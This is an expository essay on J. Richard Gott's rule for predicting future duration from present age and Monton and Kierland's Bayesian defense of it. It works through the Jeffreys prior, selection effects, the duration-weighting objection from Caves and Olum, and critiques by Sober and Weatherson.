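# Monton and Kierland's Defense of Predicting Future Duration from Present Age

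## Gott's rule and Monton and Kierland's Bayesian version of it

Gott's rule is a formula for estimating how much longer something will last from how long it has already lasted. The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published it in 1993 and later applied it to Broadway plays, world leaders and the human species. It has had many critics. In 2006, the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland partly defended it in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They hold that Gott was wrong about some of the details but right that a thing's age is often a guide to how much longer it will last.

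Their example is a visit to a park full of geysers. The visitor knows that geysers start and stop erupting, but has no idea how long an eruption usually lasts. Two geysers are erupting, each with a stopwatch beside it showing how long it has been going. In Gott's (2007) retelling in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, the first has been erupting for 10 minutes and the second for 10 years. Without the stopwatches, the visitor would make the same guess about both, but with them it seems natural to expect the second to go on for longer. It would not be surprising if the first stopped in the next few minutes, but it would be if the second did, because the visitor would have happened to arrive in the last few minutes of a ten-year eruption.

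Monton and Kierland take from this the thesis that a higher present age often, though not always, makes a longer future duration more probable. They call a change of probabilities in this direction a Gott-like shift. Present age (tp) is how long the process has lasted, future duration (tf) is how much longer it will last, and total duration (T) is the sum of the two.

The thesis implies that we should expect older things to last longer, but it doesn't specify how much longer. For example, a visitor might think the young geyser has an even chance of lasting another 3 minutes and the old one an even chance of lasting another 2 years. That visitor accepts the thesis but rejects Gott's rule, which gives exactly 10 minutes and 10 years. An objection to Gott's numbers may therefore not refute the thesis.

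### From the Berlin Wall to a general formula

Gott had the idea on a summer holiday in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. As Gott (1997) tells it in *A grim reckoning*, he had no special knowledge of East–West relations and had not come to see the Wall go up or come down. He therefore treated his visit as a random moment in the Wall's life, with a 50% chance of falling in the middle two quarters. At the beginning of that middle half, one quarter of the life is over and three quarters remain, so the future is three times as long as the past, or 24 years. At the end of it, three quarters are over and one remains, so the future is a third as long as the past, or 2⅔ years. Gott told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of standing for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down in November 1989, twenty years later. The prediction was correct, but one success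 is weak evidence for a method whose predictions should be wrong half the time.

The prediction assumes the temporal Copernican principle that, without evidence to the contrary, the moment of observation is not special in the lifetime of the thing observed. Gott uses this principle to infer a probability for the future, and he calls this inference the delta-t argument. In a passage that Bostrom (2002) quotes in *The Doomsday Argument*, Gott defines "the end" as the time when the Wall is destroyed or when no visitors are left to see it, whichever comes first.

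For publication Gott moved from 50% to 95%, the usual standard for a scientific prediction. The algebra takes a few lines. Let r be the fraction of the process's life that is already over, so that r = tp/T. If the moment of observation is random, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chance that it falls in the middle 95% of that range, between 1/40 and 39/40, is 0.95:

1/40 < tp/(tp + tf) < 39/40

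Turning the fractions upside down reverses the order:

40/39 < (tp + tf)/tp < 40

The middle term is 1 + tf/tp. Subtracting 1 throughout and multiplying by tp gives the interval:

tp/39 < tf < 39tp

This range runs from about 15 seconds to six and a half hours for the 10-minute geyser, and from about three months to 390 years for the 10-year geyser.

Nothing is special about 95%. Choose any multiple Y and ask how likely it is that the future will be at least Y times as long as the past. That happens when T is at least (1 + Y) times tp, which is to say when r is at most 1/(1 + Y). Since r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability is

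P(tf ≥ Y·tp) = 1/(1 + Y)

This is Gott's rule in its general form. A process has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it has lasted so far (Y = 1), one chance in four of lasting at least three times as long again, and one in forty of lasting at least 39 times as long again. The rule also gives the Berlin Wall interval. The chance that the Wall would last at least a third as long again was 3/4, and the chance that it would last at least three times as long again was 1/4, so the chance that its future duration would fall between the two was the 50% that Gott quoted to his friend.

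Following a letter to *Nature* by P. Buch, the physicist Carlton Caves (2000) points out in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that probability theory does not justify the delta-t argument's step from a statement about r to a prediction about tf. The visitor can make the statement about r before looking at the stopwatch, but makes the prediction after looking, and what a reading of 10 minutes implies about the time left depends on which total durations were believable beforehand. If the visitor knew that every eruption lasts exactly 12 minutes, a reading of 10 would mean that two minutes are left, and there would no longer be an even chance of another 10 minutes. The delta-t argument cannot take such knowledge into account, or even represent the visitor's lack of it.

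### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes's theorem combines a prior, the probability of a hypothesis before a piece of evidence comes in, with a likelihood, the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence.

Gott illustrates this with two urns. One holds balls numbered from 1 to 10, and the other holds balls numbered from 1 to 1,000. Somebody picks an urn at random and draws ball number 7. Each urn has a prior probability of 1/2, and the probability of drawing that ball is 1/10 from the small urn and 1/1,000 from the large one. The posterior odds are therefore 100 to 1 in favor of the small urn, a probability of about 99%.

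A problem from the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys is closer to the geyser case. A traveller in a strange town boards the first tram that comes and sees that it is number 100. If the trams are numbered from 1 upwards, how many does the town have? Jeffreys gave each possible number n a prior proportional to 1/n. The likelihood of meeting tram 100 is also 1/n if the town has at least 100 trams, and zero otherwise. The posterior is then proportional to 1/n², and the probability that there are at least N trams is 100/N, so there is an even chance of 200 or more. Gott observes that the Copernican principle gives the same answer directly, because a random passenger has an even chance of riding a tram in the lower half of the numbers.

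The stopwatch reading corresponds to the tram's number, and the total duration of the eruption to the size of the fleet. Monton and Kierland's calculation then goes as follows.

1. The prior for T is proportional to 1/T. Since T can take any value and not just whole numbers, this is a density: the probability of a range of durations is the area under the curve over that range.
2. If the eruption lasts T in all and the visitor turns up at a random moment in it, every age between 0 and T is equally likely, so the likelihood of the observed tp is 1/T. If T is less than tp, the likelihood is zero, because the eruption would already be over.
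3. The product of the two is 1/T² for T above tp. The area under 1/T² from tp to infinity is 1/tp, so multiplying by tp makes the total 1. The posterior is tp/T².

The probability that T exceeds a value x is the area under the curve beyond x, which is tp/x. Substituting (1 + Y)tp for x gives 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's rule again.

For the 10-minute geyser the posterior is 10/T². The 95% interval puts the future between 10/39 of a minute and 390 minutes, hence the total between 10 + 10/39 minutes, which equals 400/39, and 400 minutes. The area between those limits is

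10 × (39/400 − 1/400) = 380/400 = 0.95

The Bayesian version shows that the prediction comes partly from the likelihood and partly from the prior. The likelihood favors shorter eruptions among those still possible. A visitor who arrives at random is twice as likely to find the stopwatch near 10 minutes if the eruption lasts 20 minutes as if it lasts 40. Caves and the physicist Ken Olum object that such a visitor is also more likely to come upon a long eruption in the first place. A different prior would give different numbers, so Gott's exact figures depend on the choice of 1/T.

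### Why this prior

The prior 1/T is known as the Jeffreys prior. It gives equal weight to equal ratios, so an eruption of between 1 and 10 minutes is as probable beforehand as one of between 10 and 100 minutes, or of between 1 and 10 years. A flat prior, which has the same density for every duration, does not express ignorance about geysers, because it gives the range from 10 to 100 minutes ten times the weight of the range from 1 to 10. It also yields no prediction here, because multiplying it by the likelihood gives 1/T, and the area under 1/T from tp to infinity is infinite.

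Monton and Kierland report the standard view that Jeffreys's own argument for the prior relied on a discredited form of the principle of indifference, the idea that possibilities are equally probable when there is no reason to prefer one of them. They think the best argument for the prior is the one the physicist Edwin Jaynes gave in *Prior Probabilities* (1968). Jaynes starts from the requirement that people who face two problems with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities in both.

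Jaynes imagines two observers whose watches run at different rates. In the geyser park, let one visitor time eruptions in minutes and another in seconds. A duration that the first writes as T the second writes as αT, where α is 60. Call the first visitor's prior density w and the second's w′. They are talking about the same eruptions, so they must give the same probability to any stretch of durations. A stretch that is one unit wide for the first is α units wide for the second, whose density must be lower by the same factor:

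w′(αT) = w(T)/α

But the two visitors are equally ignorant. Neither knows anything about geysers that would single out a minute or a second, so consistency requires them to use the same function, and w′ is just w:

w(αT) = w(T)/α

This must hold for every α because the choice of unit is arbitrary. Setting T = 1 gives w(α) = w(1)/α, so the Jeffreys prior is the only function, up to a constant, that satisfies this condition. Caves gives the same short derivation for durations, though he rejects Gott's use of the prior.

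This property is scale invariance. Monton and Kierland explain that if the visitor misread the stopwatch, and it actually reads 10 years rather than 10 minutes, the numbers in the prediction stay the same and only the unit changes. They also require location invariance, which here means that the prediction must not depend on whether the visitor came on a Monday or a Tuesday. Both requirements seem fair for someone who knows nothing about geysers.

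Jaynes knew that he was reviving something close to the old principle of indifference. That principle applies indifference to events, which relies on intuition and often goes wrong. Jaynes instead applied it to problems, where the statement of a problem can show whether it is the same problem in other units. He also corrected the common view that the Jeffreys prior applies to any positive quantity. It applies only to a scale, something that a change of unit stretches or shrinks, such as a duration.

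The prior is compatible with geysers having a typical duration. Gott writes that he uses it because he does not know what the scale is, not because he thinks there is none. A calculation supports him. Suppose every eruption has a fixed chance λ of stopping in each short unit of time, however old it is. Total durations then have the density λe^(−λT), with a definite average of 1/λ. If the visitor has no idea of λ and gives it a Jeffreys prior, 1/λ, the density for T comes from adding up λe^(−λT) × 1/λ over all values of λ. The λs cancel, and the area under e^(−λT) is 1/T, which is the same prior that the argument from units gives.

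Gott's main defense of the prior is different, and Monton and Kierland find it circular. He argues that any intelligent observer could adopt this prior, and that if all of them did, their combined results would have to agree with the Copernican principle. In 2007 he made the point again in terms of a poll of all observers. If visitors arrive evenly throughout an eruption and each applies the 95% interval, then 95% of them will be right, however long the eruption lasts. But assuming that visitors arrive evenly is already assuming the Copernican principle. The match gives someone who accepts that principle a good reason to use the Jeffreys prior, but it doesn't provide the independent grounds for the delta-t argument that the prior was supposed to supply. Jaynes's argument is not circular in this way, because it does not refer to when the observer arrives within the life of the process.

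It does have a limit. Monton and Kierland call the Jeffreys prior a reasonable choice in the geyser story and decline to call the argument conclusive, because few real visitors are as ignorant as the one they describe. (The philosopher Elliott Sober would say that a visitor as ignorant as that should make no prediction at all.)

### A prior that does not sum to 1

The Jeffreys prior is non-normalizable, meaning that its weights for all the possible durations cannot be rescaled to add up to 1, as probabilities should. It gives the same weight to each tenfold range of durations, and there are infinitely many such ranges, toward both the very short and the very long, so the total is infinite. In his letter to *Nature*, Buch took this as a reason to think Gott's rule unreasonable.

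Monton and Kierland reply first that the posterior does sum to 1. Once the visitor has read the stopwatch, durations below tp are ruled out, and the extra factor of 1/T makes the long ones improbable enough for the total to be finite. The result is an ordinary set of probabilities that can represent somebody's opinion. Gott had given Buch the same answer, and even Caves thinks it was correct. They also reply that there is mathematics for handling such priors. In the axioms of the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, for instance, every probability that represents an opinion is conditional on something, and an unconditional prior never has to sum to anything. They acknowledge that this remains controversial and that the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach dissent.

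Jaynes's less strict view, which may be the most convincing, is that complete ignorance is an idealization. No practical problem looks the same at the size of an atom and at the size of the galaxy, so in practice the range of possible scales has limits, and the 1/T form holds between them. These limits may hardly affect the result. If the visitor rules out eruptions of more than 1,000 years, the prior still needs a lower limit to sum to 1, but any lower limit below 10 minutes has no effect on the posterior. The upper limit changes the 0.95 for the 10-minute geyser by about two parts in a hundred million.

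### Waiting beside the geyser

Using Gott's rule more than once may also conflict with Bayesian updating. A Bayesian chooses a prior once, and each posterior then serves as the prior for the next piece of evidence. But someone who applies the rule at minute 10 and again at minute 20 seems to return to the Jeffreys prior the second time instead of starting from the first posterior. If the two procedures gave different answers, the rule would not be Bayesian.

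Monton and Kierland show that they agree. Count minutes from the start of the eruption, so that it is now minute 10 and the posterior is 10/T². Suppose the visitor means to wait until minute 20. If the geyser is still going then, a fresh application of the rule will give a probability of 0.95 that the future lasts between 20/39 of a minute and 780 minutes, which means that the eruption ends between minute 20 + 20/39 and minute 800. The other method is to work out the probability of each possible ending now and revise it at minute 20:

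| The eruption ends | Probability at minute 10 | Probability at minute 20, if it is still going |
|---|---|---|
| between minute 10 and minute 20 | 0.5 | 0 |
| between minute 20 and minute 20 + 20/39 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |
| between minute 20 + 20/39 and minute 800 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| after minute 800 | 0.0125 | 0.025 |

Survival to minute 20 rules out the first row, which held half of the probability. The other rows keep their relative proportions and must now add up to 1, so each doubles. The 0.475 becomes 0.95, the same value the fresh application gives.

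The agreement holds generally. Under the posterior tp/T², the probability that the process reaches a later age s is tp/s. Dividing the posterior by this probability gives s/T², which is also what the rule gives for a process of age s. The visitor needs to assume a random arrival only once, at the first look. After that, the visitor only rules out durations that the geyser has outlived.

Monton and Kierland also distinguish this reasoning from inference to the best explanation, which it resembles. Gott likes to point out that of the five Wonders of the World still standing when the famous list was drawn up, only the pyramids survive, and they were by far the oldest. This example may be persuasive because people infer that anything so old must be sturdily built, and that sturdy things last. The geyser example may also get some of its appeal from this kind of inference. The Bayesian argument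 does not need it, because it starts with indifference about scale and then removes the durations that the evidence excludes, with no hypothesis about what keeps a geyser going.

Monton had earlier criticized Gott's reasoning. In *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, Monton and Roush (2001) argued, among other objections, that certain versions of it conflict with Bayesian updating. In a comment of 21 January 2005 on the paper's online record, Monton wrote that he now thought Gott's argument "mostly right" and that, without other information, it is reasonable to predict future duration from present age in Gott's way.

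## When present age predicts future duration and when it does not

The visitor to the geyser park knows almost nothing about geysers, but Gott has also applied the rule to things that people know a lot about. In 2000 Caves objected that Gott was offering "a universal rule, applicable no matter what other information one has". If such a rule worked, a phenomenon's age would be enough to predict its duration, and nobody would need to collect other information about it or look for the laws behind it.

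Caves tried Gott's rule on cases where the right answer is easy to calculate. In one, a captive knows that poison gas will fill the room 30 minutes after a timer starts, and wakes to find the timer at 20 minutes. The rule gives an even chance of at least 20 more minutes, but the captive has exactly 10. In another, an atom in an excited state decays after 20 minutes on average and has lasted 15 so far. The rule gives it a one in five chance of lasting another hour. The correct figure is about one in twenty, and it would be the same if the atom had become excited a second ago.

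Monton and Kierland agree that a universal rule would be silly, and think Caves has misread Gott. Their example is a colleague's class. To put figures on it, suppose the class lasts 50 minutes and began 20 minutes ago. The rule's 95% interval for the time left runs from about 30 seconds to 13 hours, which includes the true answer of 30 minutes. But the rule also gives a one in four chance that the class will go on for at least another hour, even though anyone who knows the timetable knows it will end sooner.

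Monton and Kierland therefore think the rule applies only when there is no such information, and they can cite Gott in support. Gott accepted that the age of a radioactive particle is irrelevant to someone who knows its decay rate. In 1997 he also wrote that the formula is most useful where no actuarial data exist, as with the human race, and that statistics on other people's lifespans are a better guide to one's own than the formula is.

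Gott has not kept to this limit. In the same 1997 article, he invites readers to forecast how long their current relationship will last. Ten years later he applied the formula to the marriage of Prince Charles and Princess Diana, and to himself, predicting at age 46.3 that he would live between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. In 2008, Caves acknowledged Gott's cautions but remarked that they "don't cramp his style much".

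Gott may also understand the limit differently from Monton and Kierland. He compares the formula to a telescope that locates an X-ray source inside a large box. A better telescope may later locate it in a smaller box within the first, but the first result was still correct. On this view, the rule is still valid when better information comes in, only less precise. A Bayesian cannot say that, because a person's probabilities must reflect everything they know. Someone who knows the timetable cannot also give one chance in four to another hour of class. Caves's charge is therefore fair against much of Gott's practice, but it does not apply to the version that Monton and Kierland defend.

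### Predicting without data

In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, Sober accepts that Gott's argument is meant to give way to contrary evidence. He objects that, when there is no such evidence, Gott treats the moment of observation as a random sample from the life of the process. Sober holds that this assumption is an empirical claim and, like any other, needs data to support it.

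The assumption has testable consequences. The Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969, so the 95% interval gave it between 1.3 and 1,950 more years. Sober says that counting this prediction's success as evidence is like testing whether a coin is fair by checking whether 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. A harder test would look at the ends of the range. If the assumption is right, one in forty repressive regimes that reach the age of 50 should last more than 1,950 years after that. Sober bets that the true frequency is far lower, and he is probably right, though he offers no count of regimes.

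Sober cites biological data from the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen, who found in 1973 that within various taxonomic groups a genus or family's risk of extinction does not depend on how long it has existed. Individual organisms usually show the opposite of the pattern Gott expects, since older ones are likely to die sooner. Sober allows that Broadway plays may behave as Gott expects, but sees no reason to make that the default for everything else. Where data are lacking, Sober expects most biologists would say that "you should go out and get some".

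Monton and Kierland reply that data are sometimes hard to get, and that even when they are not, a person may want a prediction before they arrive. They return to the park and imagine one geyser that has been erupting for seconds and another that has been erupting for millions of years. Sober has no data on geysers, so he should be no more surprised to see the ancient one stop than the new one, which they find strange. They suggest Sober could answer that, for all the visitor knows, nearly all geysers run for slightly longer than the ancient one has, and most of those in the park started at about the same time, so such endings are now common. They respond that this is only one possibility, and that the ending would be surprising in many others. They appeal to intuition in saying that one of those others seems more likely to be true.

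Intuition does not settle the matter. Counting the possibilities on each side doesn't show which side is more probable until somebody assigns them weights, and these weights are the prior for which Sober wants evidence. The surprise may also come partly from experience. Readers of the story have lived among things that last for seconds and things that last for centuries, and they have rarely seen something ancient end. If that is why the old geyser's end would surprise them, their intuition is already based on data, and Sober can share it without accepting a rule for people who have no data.

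Monton and Kierland say that Sober's agnosticism is rationally permissible, though they think it is hard to maintain in practice. Their reply therefore supports only the conclusion that a person without data may reasonably expect the older geyser to last longer, not that everyone must expect this.

### Special moments and selection effects

A visitor who accepts the Jeffreys prior still has to consider how the observation came about. Gott warns against using the formula at a friend's wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. He also exempts the universe, since intelligent observers could appear only long after the Big Bang. Monton and Kierland agree about the wedding but point out that being brought to see a special moment is not always a problem.

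In Monton and Kierland's counterexample, a park ranger takes the visitor to see a geyser turn purple, which it does exactly once in each eruption. The visitor arrives in time and reads the stopwatch. The moment is special, but the visitor has no idea whether geysers turn purple early or late in an eruption, so Gott's rule applies as well as it does to any other geyser in the park. The wedding differs because the guests know they are at the start of the marriage. A special moment is therefore a problem for the rule only when its position in time is what makes it special.

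The purple geyser example does depend on an assumption about when eruptions turn purple. If every eruption turned purple at minute 12, whatever its length, the visitor would learn from a reading of 12 only that the eruption had lasted that long. The visitor has to assume that the reading is equally likely to come from any point in the eruption, and Sober would ask for evidence of that too.

The wedding is an example of an observation selection effect, a bias that comes from the way an observation was made. In the standard illustration, a net catches only big fish because small ones slip through, so the catch can't show whether the pond has small fish. Monton and Kierland use the example of a tour bus. Suppose either all geysers erupt for one hour or all erupt for ten years, and a visitor doesn't know which. The bus takes the visitor to see an eruption begin and leaves after ten minutes. The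 visitor was certain to see those ten minutes on either hypothesis, so seeing them doesn't change the probability of either one.

Now suppose that the bus happens to pass another geyser whose stopwatch also reads ten minutes. A random moment in a one-hour eruption is about 88,000 times as likely to fall within that particular minute as a random moment in a ten-year eruption. On Monton and Kierland's assumptions, this reading is strong evidence for the shorter duration. (Caves and Olum's objection, that long eruptions are easier to come upon, applies here too.)

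### How survival changes the odds

Where people do have information about durations, they can use it to work out what age implies. Let S(t) be the probability that a process of a given kind lasts at least t, counting all processes of that kind from their beginnings. Among those that reach age tp, the share that go on for more than s is

P(tf > s given tp) = S(tp + s)/S(tp)

Caves uses the same formula, in slightly different notation, as the correct way to predict future duration from age. If the ratio rises with tp, greater age makes a longer future more likely, which is a Gott-like shift. If the ratio falls, greater age makes a shorter future more likely, which is an anti-Gott-like shift.

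The direction of the shift depends on the death rate, which is the risk that a process of a given age will end in the next short unit of time. A falling death rate produces a Gott-like shift, and a rising one produces an anti-Gott-like shift. If the rate is constant, age makes no difference. Gott's rule corresponds to a death rate of 1/t, where t is the present age, so a geyser twice as old as another is half as likely to stop in the next minute.

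Three simple cases, which are not Monton and Kierland's, show when present age predicts future duration and when it does not. In the first, half the processes have a mean life of 1 hour and the other half have a mean life of 100 hours. Each process is memoryless, meaning that its own death rate never changes. In the second, every process is memoryless with a mean life of 100 hours. In the third, total durations are spread evenly between 0 and 100 hours. The table gives the chance of lasting another 10 hours in each case, with Gott's rule for comparison.

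| Present age | Mixture of two kinds | One memoryless kind | Even spread, 0 to 100 hours | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 | – |
| 1 hour | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 10 hours | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 80 hours | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The mixture has a Gott-like shift even though no process in it becomes less likely to end as it ages. The short-lived processes tend to end first, and by the tenth hour the chance that a survivor is one of them has dropped from one half to about 1 in 20,000. After that, we learn nothing more from age, and the figure stays at 0.90. Under Gott's rule it would keep rising, because someone who doesn't know the timescale can never rule out an even longer-lived kind. With the even spread, the shift is anti-Gott-like, because the expected time left falls from 40 hours at age 20 to 10 hours at age 80.

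The mixture also weakens Sober's use of Van Valen. Even if the risk of extinction is constant within each group, a person should ignore age only if they already know how high that risk is. Otherwise, a group's long survival is evidence that its risk is low, which supports a Gott-like shift.

Marriages show why Monton and Kierland separate the shift from the rule. Someone who comes across a one-minute-old marriage by chance, rather than by invitation, faces no selection effect, but still should not give it an even chance of ending within the next minute, because everyone knows that hardly any marriage ends that quickly. The rule would also give a couple married for 40 years one chance in three of another 80 years together. Yet it is reasonable to expect a couple who have been married for years to stay together longer than a couple who have been married for weeks. The prior for the length of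 a marriage comes from experience and has an upper limit, so it sums to 1, unlike the Jeffreys prior. For very long marriages, more years together must eventually mean fewer expected years ahead, because the partners are old.

Political leaders provide better evidence of a real Gott-like shift. Bienen and van de Walle (1989), in *Time and Power in Africa*, studied African leaders with life tables and hazard models, which estimate how the risk of an event changes over time. They found that the risk of losing power fell the longer a leader had ruled, and that differences between countries and leaders had little effect on this pattern. The best predictor of whether a leader would lose power in a given period was how long the leader had already ruled. Gott quotes a similar conclusion from their later book, *Of Time and Power*, which covers 2,256 leaders around the world.

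These studies support the thesis that age can predict future duration, but they don't confirm Gott's numbers, and the researchers reached their result by Sober's method of collecting data. The result also doesn't carry over to governments in general. *Transfers of Governmental Power* (Alt and King 1994) discusses a dispute about cabinets. Alt and King's earlier model treated the risk of collapse as constant, which would mean no shift. Warwick and Easton argued that the risk rises with time in office, which would mean an anti-Gott-like shift.

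### Ships and pyramids

One might explain a long-serving leader's prospects by saying that anyone who has lasted so long must be good at holding power. This is inference to the best explanation, which Monton and Kierland distinguished from Gott's argument when discussing the pyramids. Gott's advice to travelers never to board a ship that has not completed a good number of voyages seems sensible for the same reason, since whatever brought the ship home so many times will probably do so again.

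Monton and Kierland grant that a Bayesian could reproduce such an inference by choosing a suitable prior, but they say this would misdescribe how the person was thinking. The two kinds of reasoning may be closer than this suggests. In the mixture, an observer who sees a process reach its tenth hour learns that it almost certainly belongs to the long-lived kind, which is also the best explanation of its survival. The practical difference is that an explanation can be checked against other evidence. A traveler who trusts a ship because its past voyages suggest a sound hull has a reason to inspect the hull, and may find that those voyages have worn it out.

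### Two plays

The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2007) argues in *Against the Copernicans* that Gott's rule leads to absurdity when someone applies it to two things at once. Suppose that play A has been running for 30 weeks and play B for 10. The rule gives A a probability of 30/40, or 0.75, of still running 10 weeks from now, and B a probability of 10/20, or 0.5. The state of affairs in which both are running began when B opened, so it is also 10 weeks old, and the rule gives it a probability of 0.5 of lasting another 10 weeks.

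Suppose B is still running in 10 weeks. The probability that A is too equals the probability that both are running divided by the probability that B is, which is 0.5/0.5 = 1, so A is certain to be running. The same calculation works for any period, so the newer play can never outlast the older one. Nobody would conclude this from knowing that A opened 20 weeks before B.

Several readers commented on the post that the rule should not apply to the joint run, because its length depends on the other two runs. A joint prior, which assigns probabilities to combinations of durations for A and B, makes this precise. If the visitor uses the Jeffreys prior for each play and treats the plays as independent, the probability that both are running in 10 weeks is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The probability that A is still running then, given that B is, is 0.75, as independence requires.

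Weatherson answers with a dilemma. If knowing how the joint run is related to the two plays makes the rule inapplicable, then the rule never applies, because everything is related to something else in this way. If this knowledge does not make the rule inapplicable, the absurd result stands.

The joint prior removes the absurdity but considerably weakens the rule. The joint run has a beginning, a known age and an unknown end, and the delta-t argument gives no reason to treat it as an exception. Many ordinary things are like it. A play, for example, runs only as long as it has both a theater and an audience. If each has lasted 10 weeks, and the rule holds for each independently, the chance that both will last another 10 weeks is one in four, while applying the rule directly to the play gives one in two. Choosing between these figures requires knowing something about plays, but the rule was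 supposed to work without such knowledge.

This is less of a problem for Monton and Kierland's thesis. With the independent priors, the chance that both plays will still be running after z weeks is 30/(30 + z) × 10/(10 + z), and it would be higher if either play were older. This shift with age is still Gott-like, although it no longer follows Gott's formula.

Two days after Weatherson's post, the economist John Quiggin (2007) pointed out on the same blog, in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans*, that statisticians and social scientists already had methods for such problems. Labor economists, for example, estimate how long unemployment lasts from how long currently unemployed people have been out of work. With a large sample, the technical problem is finding a distribution that fits. An analyst with a single observation can still get an estimate by assuming a type of distribution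 with one unknown quantity, but the width of the interval depends on that arbitrary choice. Quiggin's main objection is that people who ask such questions almost always know something relevant. Even a little prior information greatly affects the answer when there is only one observation, so Quiggin concludes that thinking about the particular case is more useful than the statistical inference.

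## The objection that long-lived processes are more likely to be observed

A long eruption is visible for longer than a short one, so a visitor who arrives at the geyser park at a random moment is more likely to see a long one. The Bayesian calculation behind Gott's rule leaves this out. Caves objected to the omission in 2000, as did Olum in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000). Olum credits the point to Buch's letter to *Nature*, and Bostrom says in *The Doomsday Argument* that he made it in a 1997 paper.

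### How the cancellation works

Suppose that eruptions last either 1 hour or 10 hours, and that one of each kind begins every minute. At any moment, 60 short eruptions and 600 long ones are in progress, so a visitor who has not yet read the stopwatch should give odds of 10 to 1 that the eruption is long. The stopwatch then shows 10 minutes. Only one of the 60 short eruptions and one of the 600 long ones began 10 minutes ago, so this reading is 10 times as likely if the eruption is short. The odds therefore return to even, as they are for eruptions in general. Any other reading below 1 hour would give the same result, while a reading of 2 hours would rule out the short kind.

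The general derivation, which follows Caves, has four steps.

1. Let w(T) be the prior density for the total duration of all eruptions, past, present and future.
2. Suppose that eruptions begin at random times within some very long period Δ. An eruption of duration T is in progress now only if it began within the last T, and the chance of that is T/Δ. The density for eruptions in progress is therefore proportional to T × w(T). The factor T is the duration weighting, which Monton and Kierland call the anthropic factor.
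3. As in Monton and Kierland's calculation, the likelihood of the observed tp is 1/T for durations above tp and zero below.
4. The T and the 1/T cancel, which leaves w(T) for durations above tp. Dividing by the survival probability S(tp) makes the total 1.

The posterior is w(T)/S(tp), which is the prior with the durations below tp removed. Gott's Bayesian derivation includes the likelihood from step 3 but not the weighting from step 2.

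Olum shows that omitting the duration weighting matters by doing the calculation with and without it for radioactive decay, where the prior is known. For Caves's 15-minute-old atom, which has an average life of 20 minutes, the correct chance of lasting another 20 minutes is 37%. Without the weighting, the calculation gives about 20%.

If the Jeffreys prior describes all eruptions, the cancellation leaves a posterior of 1/T. As with the flat prior, the total area is infinite, so the visitor gets no forecast and Gott's rule does not follow.

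### Which eruptions the prior describes

Monton and Kierland first reply that nothing in Gott's presentation requires the Jeffreys prior to cover all eruptions. The prior can just as well express the visitor's opinion about eruptions now in progress, in which case it already accounts for longer eruptions being more likely to be observed. They add that rationality doesn't require either reading.

Their reason for preferring this one is that both geysers in the story are in progress, and it seemed reasonable to make numerically the same prediction for both. This reason is weaker than they need, because Gott's rule is not the only one that treats the two geysers alike. If w(T) is proportional to 1/T^(1+k), for any positive k, the cancellation gives

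P(tf ≥ Y·tp) = 1/(1 + Y)^k

whether tp is 10 minutes or 10 years. Gott's rule is the case k = 1. With k = 2, each geyser would have one chance in four of lasting at least as long again, where Gott gives one in two. Jaynes's stricter requirement, that visitors who use different units must hold the same density, does select one value of k. But the value depends on which density the visitor applies it to. For eruptions in progress it gives k = 1. For all eruptions it gives k = 0, where the forecast breaks down.

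In 2008, Caves cited Monton and Kierland's paper as one of five showing that the earlier argument had "not been appreciated and understood". (Olum's paper is also among the five, although it endorses the argument.) Caves did not answer Monton and Kierland's replies individually, but insisted that the duration weighting is "not optional" for anyone who assumes random starting times. Their first reply is consistent with this, since it puts the weighting inside the prior instead of dropping it.

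Caves also identifies the prior that would justify Gott's predictions. It is 1/T² over all processes, and it leads to the same place as the Jeffreys prior over processes in progress:

- With w(T) = 1/T² and random starting times, the joint density for the past and future of a process in progress is proportional to w(tp + tf), which is 1/(tp + tf)².
- With the Jeffreys prior for processes in progress, the density for T is 1/T. Spreading the present moment evenly over the life of the process multiplies this by another 1/T. The joint density is again 1/(tp + tf)².

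Caves points out the equivalence. Deriving the posterior from w(T) is a matter of mathematics, and Monton and Kierland do not dispute it for processes that begin at random times. The remaining question is whether someone who doesn't know the scale should express that ignorance about all eruptions or about those in progress, which can't be settled mathematically. The second option is reasonable, since the visitor has to form an opinion only about an eruption in progress. Caves comes close to this view when he writes that Gott's rule is "your best bet" when no time scale can be identified. For a visitor who knows nothing about geysers, Caves would make the same forecast as Monton and Kierland.

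Gott gave an answer in 2007 that looks different. He accepts the weighting for someone who has data on durations, but argues that it makes no difference to someone who doesn't know the scale. His example is the number of trams in one's hometown, but the algebra also works for geysers. If eruptions again have a constant but unknown risk λ of stopping, then for a given λ, those in progress have the density λ²Te^(−λT), which includes the weighting. Integrating over λ with a Jeffreys prior gives 1/T, as it did without the weighting.

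The algebra is right, but it omits the evidence about λ that comes from seeing an eruption. A visitor is more likely to find a geyser erupting if eruptions are generally long. If 1/λ is the prior for geysers in general, finding one in progress should multiply it by the average duration, which is another 1/λ, and the sum is then flat. Gott obtains 1/T by using 1/λ as the prior of someone who already knows that the eruption is in progress. Using the prior this way amounts to Monton and Kierland's first reply.

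### When the cancellation fails

Monton and Kierland also reply that empirical information could change either the duration weighting or the 1/T likelihood, so that the two would no longer cancel.

The weighting assumes that eruptions begin at random times. Monton and Kierland consider the extreme case of a visitor who knows that every eruption there will ever be is in progress now. Long eruptions are then no more likely to be in progress than short ones, so no weighting is needed and the Jeffreys prior gives Gott's rule. They take a related case from Bostrom, who allows Gott's method only to someone convinced that their observation had to fall between the start and end of the process, however long or short it lasted. Gott's visit to Berlin does not meet this condition, because a tourist in 1950 would have found no Wall.

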